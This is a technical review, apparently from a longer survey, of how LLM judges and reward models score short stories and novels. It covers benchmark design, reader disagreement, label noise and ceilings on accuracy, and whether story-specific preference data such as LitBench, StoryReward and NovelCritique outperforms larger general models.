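The judge separates professional fiction from amateur fiction by a wide margin, so it can detect some kinds of quality. If it misjudges stories, it does so when comparing human writing with LLM writing. The LLMs' 3.3-point lead over *The New Yorker* is within the sampling error of the professional stories' average (±4.3 points). GPT-5.2's stories of similar length have a clearer lead of 5.7 points. Even on the eight criteria closest to tension, such as reader engagement, GPT-5.2 scores 83.9 and the *New Yorker* stories score 78.4.

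Sui and colleagues consider it implausible that a model could surpass such authors in a single draft. That is an assumption about quality, like the one behind StoryRMB's human-story cases. It has some support from experts, who preferred *New Yorker* stories to those written by 2023 models. The benchmark's criteria also include following instructions, which is hard to apply to published fiction that wasn't written to any.

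The miss rate reverses the order, and the gap is largest near the end, where the LLMs' stories are easy to predict. The *New Yorker* stories date from 1945 to 2019, so some may be in Qwen's training data. That would make their endings easier to guess and shrink the gap, so it can't explain the result.

It is less certain whether the miss rate measures the tension readers feel. Five humanities scholars rated the tension of six machine-written stories, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the miss rate. With six stories, a correlation that strong arises by chance fairly often (p = 0.156). The two stories with the highest miss rates, 86.5% and 85.8%, got average ratings of 2.6 and 4.8 out of 5.

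A second check compared Qwen3-8B's verdicts on 600 predicted endings with people's. Qwen3-8B matched 68.3% of the verdicts on which two people agreed, close to the 70.5% of the time that two people agreed with each other. But its agreement was much weaker than people's in the late part of the stories, where the miss rate differs most between professionals and LLMs. Its prompt also let it accept any predicted ending with the right general direction, while annotators had to reject an ending unless its specific event occurred.

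A story can also be unpredictable because it makes no sense, as Sui and colleagues acknowledge. A policy trained on the miss rate alone could raise its score by writing arbitrary endings.

The same paper also varied the stories themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each wrote stories for 32 prompts, first in one pass and then from a detailed plan. The plan was adapted from an existing story and specified what each scene should reveal or withhold. With the plans, the miss rate in the last fifth of the stories rose from 13.7% to 34.0% for Sonnet, from 18.5% to 29.6% for Opus and from 32.9% to 44.3% for GPT-5.2. The LLM judge's scores changed by +3.0, −1.1 and −2.6 points respectively, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

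The judge did not consistently favor stories that gave away much less of their endings, even when the writer and premise were the same. This is the best evidence here that an LLM judge can overlook tension. It would be stronger if people had compared both versions of every story, because the plans may have improved the tension but harmed something else.

Sui and colleagues also say that language models cannot measure suspense reliably, citing a 2025 study by Matlin and colleagues that compared the models' judgements of suspense with people's. Their own experiment used one judge with a fixed list of criteria, and a reward model trained on preferences between stories might respond to tension differently.

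### Habits from general chat

Most public reward models were trained on preferences between assistants' answers, where the worse answer often contains a mistake or ignores an instruction. This may teach a model to find errors but not how to choose between two sound texts. *Beyond Correctness* filtered out texts with serious errors, and reward models scored near chance on the rest, which fits this idea. However, many of the less preferred texts probably still have obvious faults.

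Four of the scalar reward models in Xia and colleagues' results share the same base, Llama 3.1 8B, so comparing them isolates the effect of training data fairly well. The three trained on general preference data score at most 31.1% on StoryRMB, while the StoryReward model, trained on story pairs, scores 61.4%. The models also differ in training method, and the same team built StoryReward and the benchmark, using forum stories and LLM verdicts for both. Still, the 30-point gap is large enough to make training data a likely cause.

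*Beyond Correctness* does not show that reward models misjudge stories because they learned to detect errors. A model that had learned only to detect errors should be near chance when neither story has any. Skywork-Reward (Gemma 2 27B) did far worse than chance on the paper's English fiction but better than chance on its non-fiction, so its training seems to have taught it preferences that mislead it on fiction. Perhaps it rewards clear and direct statements, which help in an assistant's answer but can spoil a story that depends on implication. To test whether errors in the training data are the reason, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on equal numbers of chat pairs, one set with mistakes in the rejected answers and one without, and compare them on stories.

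## How accurate could any model be when readers disagree?

Pairwise accuracy counts the chosen story as the right answer, but for stories that only means more people preferred it. Other readers may reasonably prefer the rejected one, so even a perfect model would score below 100% on most tests. The size of the gap depends on how evenly readers split, how many readers judged each pair, and how many labels are mistaken.

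### When readers split

Suppose 70% of readers prefer story A to story B. A model that always predicts the majority's choice picks A, and a randomly chosen reader agrees with it 70% of the time. No model can do better without information about that particular reader.

If 70% of readers prefer story A to story B, a model that picks A agrees with a random reader 70% of the time. Two random readers both pick A 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both pick B 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so they agree with each other only 58% of the time. A model that predicts the majority preference can therefore agree with readers more often than they agree with one another.

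The highest accuracy a model can reach rises with the number of readers behind each label. If 70% of readers prefer the same story in every pair, a model that always picks that story matches a single reader's choice 70% of the time. It matches the majority choice of three readers 78% of the time, and that of eleven readers 92% of the time.

Real pairs do not all split 70–30, so the agreement between two readers only gives a range for the ceiling. If two readers agree on a share q of all pairs, the best possible accuracy against one reader's choices lies between these limits:

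q ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ 0.5 + √((q − 0.5) / 2)

If two readers agree on 58% of pairs (q = 58%), the highest accuracy any model could reach is between 58% and 70%. It is 70% if readers split 70–30 on every pair, and 58% if they are unanimous on 16% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest.

### When labels are wrong

A label can also contradict what most readers would choose, for instance because a few stray votes decided it. Let e be the share of such labels and a the share of pairs on which a judge picks the story that most readers would choose. If the judge's mistakes have nothing to do with the labels' mistakes, then:

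measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A judge that is right on 90% of pairs, tested on labels of which 15% are wrong, scores 78% if its errors are independent of the label errors. That score includes the 76.5% of pairs where judge and label are both right (0.90 × 0.85) and the 1.5% where both are wrong and so agree (0.10 × 0.15).

These numbers are illustrative. The best reward models trained on LitBench do score 78%, but Fein and colleagues give no estimate of how many labels are wrong, and the same score fits very different judges:

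| Share of wrong labels | Score of a perfect judge | True accuracy of a judge that scores 78% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 78% |
| 5% | 95% | 81% |
| 10% | 90% | 85% |
| 15% | 85% | 90% |
| 20% | 80% | 97% |

Wrong labels also shrink the measured differences in accuracy between judges. If 15% of labels were wrong, the five-point gap between 78% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73% would correspond to a true gap of about seven points.

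The formula fails when the judge and the labels make the same mistakes, because the judge's errors then count as correct. That could happen on StoryRMB, where LLMs proposed many of the labels, and on LitBench, where the preferred story is always the later one.

### Do the benchmarks report a human ceiling?

LitBench, StoryRMB and WritingPreferenceBench do not report how well people would do on their tests. Researchers could easily measure this by having new readers judge a sample of the test pairs and counting how often each reader matched the label.

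For LitBench, the closest evidence on this question comes from a separate study with 46 crowdworkers. For each of 40 premises, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories, and the workers compared the stories the reward model ranked best and worst. They preferred the higher-ranked story 56.4% of the time, according to the EACL version of the paper by Fein and colleagues. In the July 2025 version, Fein and colleagues treated the roughly 40% disagreement as room for improvement.

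Some of it may be, but the 78% measures agreement with a vote total, while the 56.4% measures agreement with individual readers. The formula above treats a single reader's choice as a label that may be wrong, even though the reader has made no mistake. If readers split 61–39 on every pair and the model picked the majority's favorite 78% of the time, individual readers would agree with it 56% of the time. The model could therefore be as accurate on new stories as on LitBench, or much less accurate if the pairs had clear favorites. Each pair had 10 to 13 readers, enough to tell these cases apart, but the paper doesn't report how evenly they split.

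StoryRMB leaves out the human-story cases on which annotators were unsure, which probably raised the highest accuracy a model could reach on it, but some of its other labels may reflect only the LLMs' order. For a separate test of best-of-n selection, Xia and colleagues had two annotators independently rank the same 16 stories and a senior annotator settle the differences. They could have measured human agreement from the two rankings, but they don't report a figure.

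The accuracy ceiling for WritingPreferenceBench depends on how many labels come from a 2–1 split among the three annotators, a number *Beyond Correctness* does not specify. If all three agreed on half the pairs and split 2–1 on the other half, an annotator would match the label 83% of the time on average. If every pair were a 2–1 split, the figure would be 67%, slightly below the 68.7% that Doubao-1.5-Pro scored in English.

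### How often do people agree?

Two studies from 2026 give very different answers. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026) used stories a few sentences long in which a new event replaces an original one, so that the ending has to change. For each of 50 such stories, one person and three small LLMs each wrote a new ending. Three annotators rated all 200 results without knowing who wrote them. They rated logic, rationality and completeness on three-point scales. They also marked stages of the plot, such as a disruption and an attempt to repair it, which gave each text a score from 1 to 5 for narrative structure.

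In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) checked an LLM judge on 100 machine-written stories. Their annotators answered yes-or-no questions about each story, such as whether it was complete, and assigned it a genre, tone and style. The table shows some results from both studies.

| Study | Question | People with people | LLM with people |
|---|---|---|---|
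| Liu and colleagues (correlation) | Logic | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| | Completeness | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| | Average of all four | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (share of identical answers) | Coherence | 97.0% | 92.7% |
| | Completeness | 100.0% | 94.1% |
| | Genre | 80.6% | 82.7% |
| | Average of all seven | 91.6% | 89.9% |

Agreement on completeness was perfect in one study and modest in the other. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos asked whether a story had a beginning, a development and a resolution, without breaking off. Liu and colleagues asked whether a retelling kept every key stage of the original plot, which takes more interpretation.

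Readers can disagree even about whether a story is logical. In one retelling, Evan goes to buy a bicycle, forgets his money and then looks around the store for something else he can afford. Two of the three annotators gave it full marks for logic, one of them assuming that Evan still had his everyday cash. The third gave it the lowest mark, because a man without money can't afford anything. Both readings are defensible, so more careful annotators would not remove the disagreement.

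The share of identical answers includes agreement by chance. If two annotators each passed a random 95% of stories, they would agree on 90.5% of them. Most stories probably did pass in the study by Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, since their judge gave an ordinary Llama model's stories an average of 0.92 out of 1 for quality. A correlation can understate agreement, because when nearly all stories get the same rating, a few disagreements are enough to pull it close to zero.

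Finally, people and LLMs were measured against different targets. Liu and colleagues compared each annotator with the median of the other two, but compared Gemini 3 Flash with the median of all three, which is steadier. By a standard formula for averaged ratings, a correlation of 0.40 with two other annotators implies a correlation of about 0.33 between any two annotators. A fourth, equally reliable annotator would then reach 0.44 against all three, the same as Gemini. Gemini was therefore about as good as an average annotator. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos explain their judge's lead on genre the same way, since they compared it with the pooled human answer, which is less affected by individual annotators' quirks.

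None of these questions was about which of two stories is better, so neither 0.40 nor 91.6% is a ceiling for a story reward model. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* comes closer, because its readers chose between two excerpts. If chance agreement was about 50%, its kappas of 0.41 for trained readers and 0.08 for ordinary readers mean that two trained readers agreed on roughly 70% of pairs and two ordinary readers on 54%. By the limits above, the best possible accuracy in predicting one trained reader's choices would be between 70% and 82%, and one ordinary reader's between 54% and 64%. This is a rough estimate from one set of excerpts, but it suggests that even an excellent model would often fail to predict an ordinary reader's choice.

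### Why LLMs rank systems better than single stories

An LLM judge can be poor at comparing two stories and still be good at comparing the systems that wrote them. Chhun and colleagues measured both abilities in 2024 on 1,056 stories, most of them by language models from before ChatGPT. Human raters and LLMs scored every story from 1 to 5 on six criteria. To measure story-level agreement, the researchers correlated each LLM's scores with the average human scores over all stories. To measure system-level agreement, they first averaged the scores for each system's stories and then correlated the averages.

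The best LLM, Beluga-13B, had a Kendall correlation with human ratings of 0.25 at the story level and 0.70 at the system level. If there are no ties, it ordered 62.5% of story pairs and 85% of system pairs as people did. Individual raters reached 0.73 at the system level, but this figure is inflated because each rater's own scores were part of the average they were compared with.

An LLM can rank systems more accurately than single stories because averaging its scores cancels out random errors. Suppose people rate one system's stories half a point higher than another's, and the LLM's score for each story has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. Given one story from each system, the LLM would order them correctly 64% of the time. If it averaged its scores for 96 stories from each system, it would order the systems correctly more than 99.9% of the time.

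The human scores were also noisy. Averaged over three raters, they had a reliability of about 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, which limits even a perfect judge to a story-level Kendall correlation of roughly 0.4. Beluga's correlation of 0.25 looks better against that limit. Its scores were very stable, with reliabilities between 0.80 and 0.93 over three repeated runs, but an LLM with consistent scores may be making the same mistakes each time.

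Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with people. Their annotators agreed only weakly on single retellings, yet their average ratings put the human writers and the three LLMs in the same order on all four measures, with the humans first.

Averaging over more stories does not remove an error that affects all of a system's stories alike. The panel in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* ranked two DeepSeek models in the opposite order to people, and more stories would only have made its ranking look more certain.

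A reward model needs to be accurate at the story level, because best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning both compare several stories that the same language model wrote for the same premise. The ability to tell a strong system from a weak one is little help in those comparisons.

### Do different kinds of reader have different tastes?

Some disagreement is random, and some reflects stable differences in taste. Marco and colleagues looked for these stable differences in five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They described each story by 17 measurable features, such as sentence length, readability, variety of topics and changes in sentiment. For each reader, they took pairs of stories that the reader had rated differently, calculated the difference in each feature, and trained a small model to predict the preferred story from those differences. They then grouped readers by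 the features that mattered most in each reader's model.

The readers fell into two groups. One was mostly ordinary readers, whose models relied on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. The other was mostly literary experts, whose models gave more weight to variety of topics, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and sentiment. Literature students appeared in both. The grouping method did not use the readers' backgrounds, so Marco and colleagues take the match between groups and backgrounds as evidence of real reader profiles.

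The match could also come from the datasets. The share of comparisons in which readers favored the AI text varied enormously, but so did the texts:

| Readers | AI writer | Human writers | AI text preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | Small fine-tuned BART model | Average writers | 57.6% |
| Literature students | 12 LLMs | Writing students | 23.0% |
| Literary critics | GPT-4 | Patricio Pron, a published author | 13.1% |
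| Critics and writers | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | *New Yorker* authors | 2.2% |

The experts mostly compared writing by professionals with writing by LLMs, while the business students judged short film synopses by average writers. A reader's model can only give weight to features that vary among the texts that reader saw, so the two datasets could split readers into two groups even if they all had the same taste. The study of excerpts above is better evidence that tastes differ, because its trained and untrained readers disagreed about the same texts.

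Stable differences in taste can limit the accuracy of a model that gives each story one score for everybody. Suppose 90% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group prefer story A to story B. Overall, 55% of readers prefer A, so a model with one score per story can agree with readers at most 55% of the time. A model that is given each reader's group could pick A for the first group and B for the second, and agree with readers 85% of the time.

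Some researchers now build models for individual readers. *StoryLens* (2026) describes a system that rewrites a story to suit a reader's preference profile, using data from real readers' reviews. One model is first trained to score how well a rewrite fits a profile, and its scores are then used as a reward to train the rewriting model. *PREFINE* (2025) personalizes stories with a simulated critic and a set of criteria for each user. One of its datasets records which of two plots a reader chose on criteria such as surprise, and the other pairs film synopses with the reader's IMDb reviews and ratings. The plot choices are better evidence of taste in stories, because a film's rating also depends on its acting and direction.

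In *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) instead recommend that researchers stop pursuing one general benchmark of narrative quality and develop measures of individual narrative attributes, based on theories of narrative. This avoids deciding whose taste counts. But agreement on attributes can also be weak, as the ratings of the retellings show, and a developer who wants to know which draft readers will prefer would still have to decide how much each attribute matters to those readers.

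## Does a large preference dataset beat a larger general-purpose model?

On LitBench and StoryRMB, the best small models trained on story preference pairs beat every LLM judge in the published comparisons, all from 2024 and 2025. But the people who built each test also built the training set. The results also depend heavily on the choice of training pairs, the base model and the prompts given to the LLM judges.

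### Training on forum votes

Fein and colleagues trained their reward models on 43,827 pairs of forum stories, mostly from 2014 to 2022, filtered by the same rules as the LitBench test pairs. Their best scalar model, built on an 8-billion-parameter (8B) Llama model, picked the chosen story in 78% of test pairs. Their best generative model, built on a 7B Qwen model, scored slightly lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best LLM judge, reached 73.1%, so the scalar model got about 120 more of the 2,480 pairs right.

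With only a prompt, Llama 3.1 8B reached 58.1%. Training on story pairs therefore added about 20 points, while replacing Llama with Claude 3.7 Sonnet added 15. Training an 8B model took at most a day on a machine with eight GPUs. Fein and colleagues conclude that training on the right preferences matters more than the number of parameters.

The trained model beat Claude on this test, but it had an advantage that has little to do with judging stories well. It had seen tens of thousands of examples of what this forum upvotes, while Claude had only a prompt. The later story wins every pair, so the trained model could also have learned any stylistic habits of late posters.

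The advantage mostly disappears on other people's tests. The table sets the scores of Fein and colleagues' best model on Chakrabarty and colleagues' Writing Quality benchmark beside those of two LLM judges:

| Dataset | Best LitBench-trained model | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | 50.2% | 67.7% | 7.5% |
| Art or Artifice | 47.2% | 85.4% | 56.2% |
| LAMP test set | 47.8% | 41.4% | 37.8% |
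| Style Mimic | 66.8% | 67.5% | 47.7% |
| LM Arena | 53.8% | 59.6% | 55.4% |
| Average | 53.1% | 64.3% | 40.9% |

On average, o3 beats the small model by 11 points. The small model beats GPT-4o, but mainly because GPT-4o nearly always picks the AI imitation in Synthetic Mirror. WQRM, Chakrabarty and colleagues' small model, beat o3 by ten points on this benchmark but did no better than guessing on StoryRMB. A small model can therefore be excellent at predicting the kind of label it was trained on and still do no better than guessing on another kind.

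However, there is some evidence that part of what the small model learned from the forum carries over to machine-written stories. In the July 2025 version of Fein and colleagues' paper, crowdworkers compared new stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. They agreed with the LitBench-trained model's ranking slightly more often than chance, but with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's only at chance.

### What a larger model adds

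Fein and colleagues also trained models of different sizes, starting at 1 billion parameters. Size mattered in different ways for different kinds of evaluator:

- **LLM judges** without training improved clearly with size.
- **Generative reward models** that output only a letter did not improve significantly. Fein and colleagues suggest that a model of 1B or 1.5B would do about as well as a larger one.
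- **Scalar reward models** depended on which company's base model they used, especially at 3B and below.

The flat result for generative models has at least two possible explanations. Perhaps a small model can already learn everything these pairs contain about the forum's taste. Or wrong labels may limit even a perfect judge to a score not far above 78%, leaving a larger model little room to improve.

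Some developers released general reward models in two sizes, which allows a separate check on the effect of size. On StoryRMB, the two Skywork models score 31.0% (8B) and 32.7% (27B), and the two InternLM2 models score 18.7% (7B) and 21.3% (20B). Roughly tripling the size changed accuracy by less than three points, which is within sampling error. On the English pairs of WritingPreferenceBench, Xu and colleagues list a lower score for the larger Skywork model (46.8%) than for the smaller one (53.1%). The two Skywork models also differ in their base models, which come from different companies. Still, none of this suggests that a larger model trained on general chat preferences will learn to judge stories.

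Larger LLM judges don't reliably do better either. Chen, Dong and colleagues tested judges on WritingPreferenceBench, where Qwen3-32B scored 61.6% without reasoning and 63.9% with it, while the flagship Qwen3-Max scored 58.8%. The sampling error is about six points, so the order could be chance, but a large benefit from size should have been visible.

Spangher and colleagues offer an explanation for why preference data might supply something that size does not. Written criteria predicted the forum's votes less well than a model trained directly on the stories, and they tried judges of different sizes and families to make sure that a weak judge was not the cause of this gap. A stronger model given the same criteria would then still miss part of voters' taste, which a model trained on votes can learn from examples. Across seven fields, from mathematics to humor, the gap was larger where more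 people took part in the judgement, and largest for community votes. Training data should therefore help most when the labels come from a crowd, as LitBench's do.

The data must be about stories, though. Li, Wang and colleagues, in their paper on EnGRICH, trained Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 12B on several mixtures of preference data and tested them on LitBench:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
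| None (prompt only) | 62.8% | 67.0% |
| 12,000 human critiques of assistants' answers | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| 60,000 mixed pairs, trained directly on the preferences | 64.3% | 69.3% |
| 60,000 mixed pairs, EnGRICH method | 65.7% | 69.6% |

Training only on critiques of assistants' answers made both models worse at predicting story votes. The 60,000 mixed pairs, which include some of LitBench's training pairs alongside pairs about code, mathematics, safety and general chat, raised accuracy by only 1.5 to 3 points. Fein and colleagues' 8B model gained 20 points from 43,827 pairs of stories. Li, Wang and colleagues also used a different training method and adjusted only small add-on layers instead of all the weights, so the mixture may not fully explain the smaller gain.

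### More pairs, lower accuracy

Fein and colleagues could have had far more training data by filtering less. To find out whether the filters were worth the loss, they trained scalar models on three versions of the forum data. All three models used the same base, the 1B version of Llama 3.2, and faced the same LitBench test:

| Training set | Pairs | At least 10 votes per story | Minimum vote gap | Winner posted later | Balanced for length | Accuracy levels off at |
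|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | 43,827 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Above both others |
| Without the time rule | 395,000 | Yes | Yes | No | No | 65% |
| Without the vote minimum | 1.03 million | No | Yes | Yes | No | 70% |

Training on 9 or 23 times as many pairs gave a worse model. With both larger sets, accuracy stopped rising before training ended, so more pairs of the same kind would not have closed the gap.

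Without the time rule, many labels reflect early posting more than readers' taste. With the rule but without length balancing, the model learned to favor the longer story. It still reached 70% accuracy on a test where length gives no help. This is possible if the bias helps on some pairs and hurts on others. For example, a model that picks the longer story 70% of the time could be right on 90% of pairs where the longer story won and on 50% of pairs where the shorter one won.

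The experiment shows that a small set of clean pairs can be more useful than a larger, noisier one, but it probably exaggerates the difference. The test pairs passed the same filters as the smallest training set, so that set matches the test best even if its labels are no closer to what readers think. Testing all three models on direct comparisons by readers would separate the effect of cleaner labels from the effect of matching the test. Fein and colleagues also used only a 1B model here, and a larger one might handle noisy labels better.

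### Where StoryReward's 100,000 pairs come from

Xia and colleagues trained StoryReward mostly on labels that come from rules about how the two stories in a pair were produced, whereas LitBench's training labels all come from votes. They report about 100,000 pairs, but their statistics list 93,729, with an average length of 2,802 words. The human-written stories come from Douban, a Chinese website, and a public collection of r/WritingPrompts stories.

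| Method | Pairs | Chosen text | Rejected text | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-generated premise | About 6,000 | Human story with more readers | Human story with fewer readers | Readership |
| Controlled rewriting | About 30,000 | Human story | The same story, partly rewritten by an LLM | Assumption that the original is better |
| Human-guided continuation | About 10,000 | LLM text based on human writing | LLM text without that help | Assumption that the help improves the text |
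| Machine pairs | About 48,000 | LLM story | LLM story | Another LLM's verdict, or the size of the writer |

The 48,000 is what remains of the 93,729 after the other three methods. Readers' behavior therefore decides only about 6% of the labels.

Douban's stories have no premises, so Xia and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate them. They paired stories that shared a genre or an author's column, gave GPT-4o both titles and abstracts, and had it write a premise that could have led to either story. They treated the story with more readers as the preferred one. Readership is a weaker signal than upvotes because an attractive title can draw readers before they know whether the story is good. Xia and colleagues removed pairs with very few readers but mention no correction for posting time or length, the two factors that mattered in the LitBench experiment.

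In **controlled rewriting**, an LLM received a human story and rewrote one part or aspect of it, such as the ending or the emotional tone. Xia and colleagues describe the results as readable but deliberately flawed. But most of the prompts they print don't ask for flaws. One tells the LLM to make plain narration "more evocative, poetic, and rhythmical", and another asks it to add characters' inner conflicts to make the passage more vivid. With prompts like these, the rewrite, which the dataset treats as the rejected version, is worse than the original only if the LLM fails to do what it was told. Xia and colleagues checked 20 samples to test whether the rewrites were worse, which is few for 30,000 pairs.

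**Human-guided continuation.** In the printed prompts, the guided LLM gets a title and the opening of a human story to rewrite and extend, while the unguided LLM gets only the title. Xia and colleagues again checked 20 pairs and found the guided version better. Both stories come from LLMs, so a reward model can't pick the better one by recognizing human prose.

About half of StoryReward's training pairs relied on larger general-purpose models. In some, a larger LLM chose between two stories by smaller ones. In others, the larger model's story automatically counted as the better one, for example a story by the 70B Llama model over one by the 8B version. Because larger models supplied much of the preference data, StoryReward's results can't cleanly show that such data beats a larger model.

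Xia and colleagues first used the human originals as the chosen texts, which produced the model that scored below 30% on StoryRMB. They later replaced this method with human-guided continuation. The Bradley-Terry loss helps explain the low score. Each pair pushes the model's weights in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model already assigns to the correct answer. At the start of training, P is about 0.5, so the push is also about 0.5. Once the model finds a cue that separates human from machine text, the scores may differ by 5 points on nearly every pair. P is then 0.993 and the push is 0.007, about a seventieth of its starting size. Training has practically stopped, and nothing has required the model to learn about plot or character. The cue may have failed on StoryRMB because it was specific to the LLM that wrote the rejected continuations.

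### How much StoryReward gained

Xia and colleagues trained two scalar models on the same data, one from Qwen3-8B and one from Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares them with their base models, which judged from a prompt, and with GPT-4o. The categories are based on the LLMs' scores for each case, so they are only a rough guide to what made the chosen story better.

| Model | All cases | Coherence | Creativity | Characterization | Fluency | Relevance |
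|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompt only | 53.5% | 55.8% | 53.1% | 47.0% | 60.4% | 48.5% |
| StoryReward (Qwen) | 75.0% | 77.5% | 78.8% | 71.6% | 74.2% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 24.3% | 22.3% | 30.5% | 25.1% | 16.9% | 24.9% |
| StoryReward (Llama) | 61.4% | 64.5% | 60.8% | 62.3% | 53.8% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 66.3% | 63.4% | 63.7% | 66.0% | 73.3% | 67.6% |

Training added 21.5 points for Qwen and 37.1 for Llama. These large gains are the best evidence that story pairs can make up for a small model.

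Xia and colleagues write that StoryReward outperforms much larger models, but only the Qwen version does. The Llama version scores below both GPT-4o and Grok-3, which reached 62.4%. The two versions have the same number of parameters and the same training data, but their scores differ by 13.6 points, more than the 8.7 points between the Qwen version and GPT-4o. The choice of base model mattered as much here as the choice between training a model and prompting a larger one.

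An LLM without story training can also do better than 66.3%. The method of Chhun and colleagues, in which an LLM rates each story separately, matched about 76% of all the labels, level with StoryReward's 75.0%. LLMs helped produce the labels, which may inflate both scores, since LLM verdicts also decided many of StoryReward's training pairs.

### Which pairs made the difference

Xia and colleagues retrained the Qwen version three times. Each time, they replaced one kind of pair with the same number of machine pairs, in which a larger model's story beats a smaller one's.

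| Pairs removed | Reported accuracy | Accuracy recalculated from the five categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Back-generated premises | 73.9% | 75.0% |
| Human-guided continuation | 72.8% | 73.7% |
| Controlled rewriting | 69.9% | 69.4% |

The last column weights each category's accuracy by its number of cases, which reproduces the reported total for the full model but not for the other three. By this calculation, removing the back-generated premises did not lower accuracy. The sampling error is about ±2.5 points, so only the controlled rewriting clearly affected accuracy, whether we use the reported or the recalculated totals. It is also the largest of the three groups and the only one that directly compares human prose with machine prose.

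Even without it, the model scored about 70%, 16 points above Qwen3-8B with a prompt and still ahead of GPT-4o, so most of the gain doesn't depend on any one kind of human data. Nobody has reported results with all three kinds removed, leaving only machine pairs. If that model also scored near 70%, the human stories would have contributed little, and StoryReward would mainly reproduce larger models' judgements in a smaller model.

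Human data may help more with some cases than others. When Xia and colleagues removed either the back-generated premises or the human-guided continuations, accuracy on creativity cases fell from 78.8% to 70.4%, while accuracy on coherence and characterization rose.

### Did StoryReward learn to recognize human prose?

A model that can spot human prose has an advantage on StoryRMB, because the human story is the right answer in all 509 cases that include one. StoryReward had 30,000 pairs to learn this skill from, and the skill is clearly learnable. A November 2026 paper reports in its title that *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*.

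Recognizing human prose could explain nearly all of the Llama version's score, but not the Qwen version's. A model that got all 509 human-story cases right would need only 187 of the 624 machine-only cases to reach the Llama version's 61.4% overall. That is 30%, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. To reach the Qwen version's 75.0%, it would need 341 of the 624, or 55%. The Qwen version must therefore be able to tell better machine stories from worse ones, even if it gets every human-story case right.

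The Qwen version favors uneven sentence lengths, which suggests that it has some preference for human prose. Xia and colleagues suspect that it learned to favor uneven lengths from the human stories in its training data.

However, StoryReward also chose better drafts than other reward models when a single LLM had written all 16 candidates, so recognizing human prose could not have helped it there.

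A test on pairs of human-written stories would remove the cue. LitBench is such a test, but Xia and colleagues do not report StoryReward's score on it. LitBench's own models could not have learned the difference between human and machine prose from their training pairs, because humans wrote both stories in each pair. That probably explains why the best of them scored 50.2% on Synthetic Mirror, where a detector of AI text scores 100%.

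### Do the training and test stories overlap?

StoryReward's English training stories and StoryRMB's human stories both come from collections of r/WritingPrompts posts. If the same story appears in both, the model may have memorized it. The risk is greatest for controlled rewriting, because the human original is always the chosen text in those pairs, as it is in StoryRMB's human-story cases, so the model could also have memorized that the story was preferred.

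Xia and colleagues took StoryRMB's human stories from the test portion of Fan and colleagues' dataset. They do not say which portion their training stories came from, or whether they removed the 600 test premises from the training data. If they trained only on the other portions, the training data should overlap little with StoryRMB.

Even a modest overlap would matter, because the Qwen version leads GPT-4o by about 99 cases, and a human story is the answer in 509 cases. However, Xia and colleagues trained on the data for only one pass, and a model seldom memorizes long texts after seeing them once. It could still learn something about a premise, such as what kind of story people wrote for it.

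Other researchers guarded against overlap between training and test data. Fein and colleagues separated their training and test stories by date, and Spangher and colleagues split their data so that no premise appeared in both sets. Xia and colleagues could settle the question by searching their training data for the 600 premises and rescoring StoryReward without any matching cases.

### Reader reviews and whole novels

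Training data also beat size on much longer texts, at least among models from 2024. In *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, Yang and Jin (2025) collected 600 novels published between 2024 and January 2025, with about 340,000 reader reviews from Goodreads. The novels average 121,000 tokens, or roughly 90,000 words. They trained NovelCritique, a model based on Llama 3.1 8B, on 176,000 reviews of 450 of the novels and tested it on the other 150.

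NovelCritique evaluates a novel using only GPT-4o's chapter-by-chapter summary of the plot and characters and a few excerpts that show the writing style. It writes a critique of aspects such as plot and characters, followed by an overall assessment and a rating.

Yang and Jin made two corrections to the reviews. People with moderate opinions write fewer reviews, so for each book they dropped reviews until the ratings matched the full distribution of its stars. They also adjusted for strict and generous reviewers:

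adjusted rating = (rating − reviewer's mean) / reviewer's standard deviation × site's standard deviation + site's mean

If a strict reviewer's ratings averaged 3.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0, and the site's ratings averaged 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8, four stars from this reviewer would become 4.8.

Yang and Jin tested each model by correlating its overall score for each book with the book's average reader rating. The last column converts the Kendall correlation into the share of book pairs that the model ranks in the same order as readers, assuming no ties.

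| Model | Method | Kendall correlation | Pairs in readers' order |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelCritique (8B) | Summary | 0.277 | 64% |
| GPT-4o | Chapter by chapter, then averaged | 0.152 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | Summary | 0.134 | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Summary | 0.130 | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Summary | 0.124 | 56% |

Using the 70B Llama model instead of the 8B model made almost no difference to the correlation, while training the 8B model on reviews more than doubled it. With 150 books, each correlation has a sampling error of about ±0.11, so NovelCritique probably does outperform GPT-4o, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

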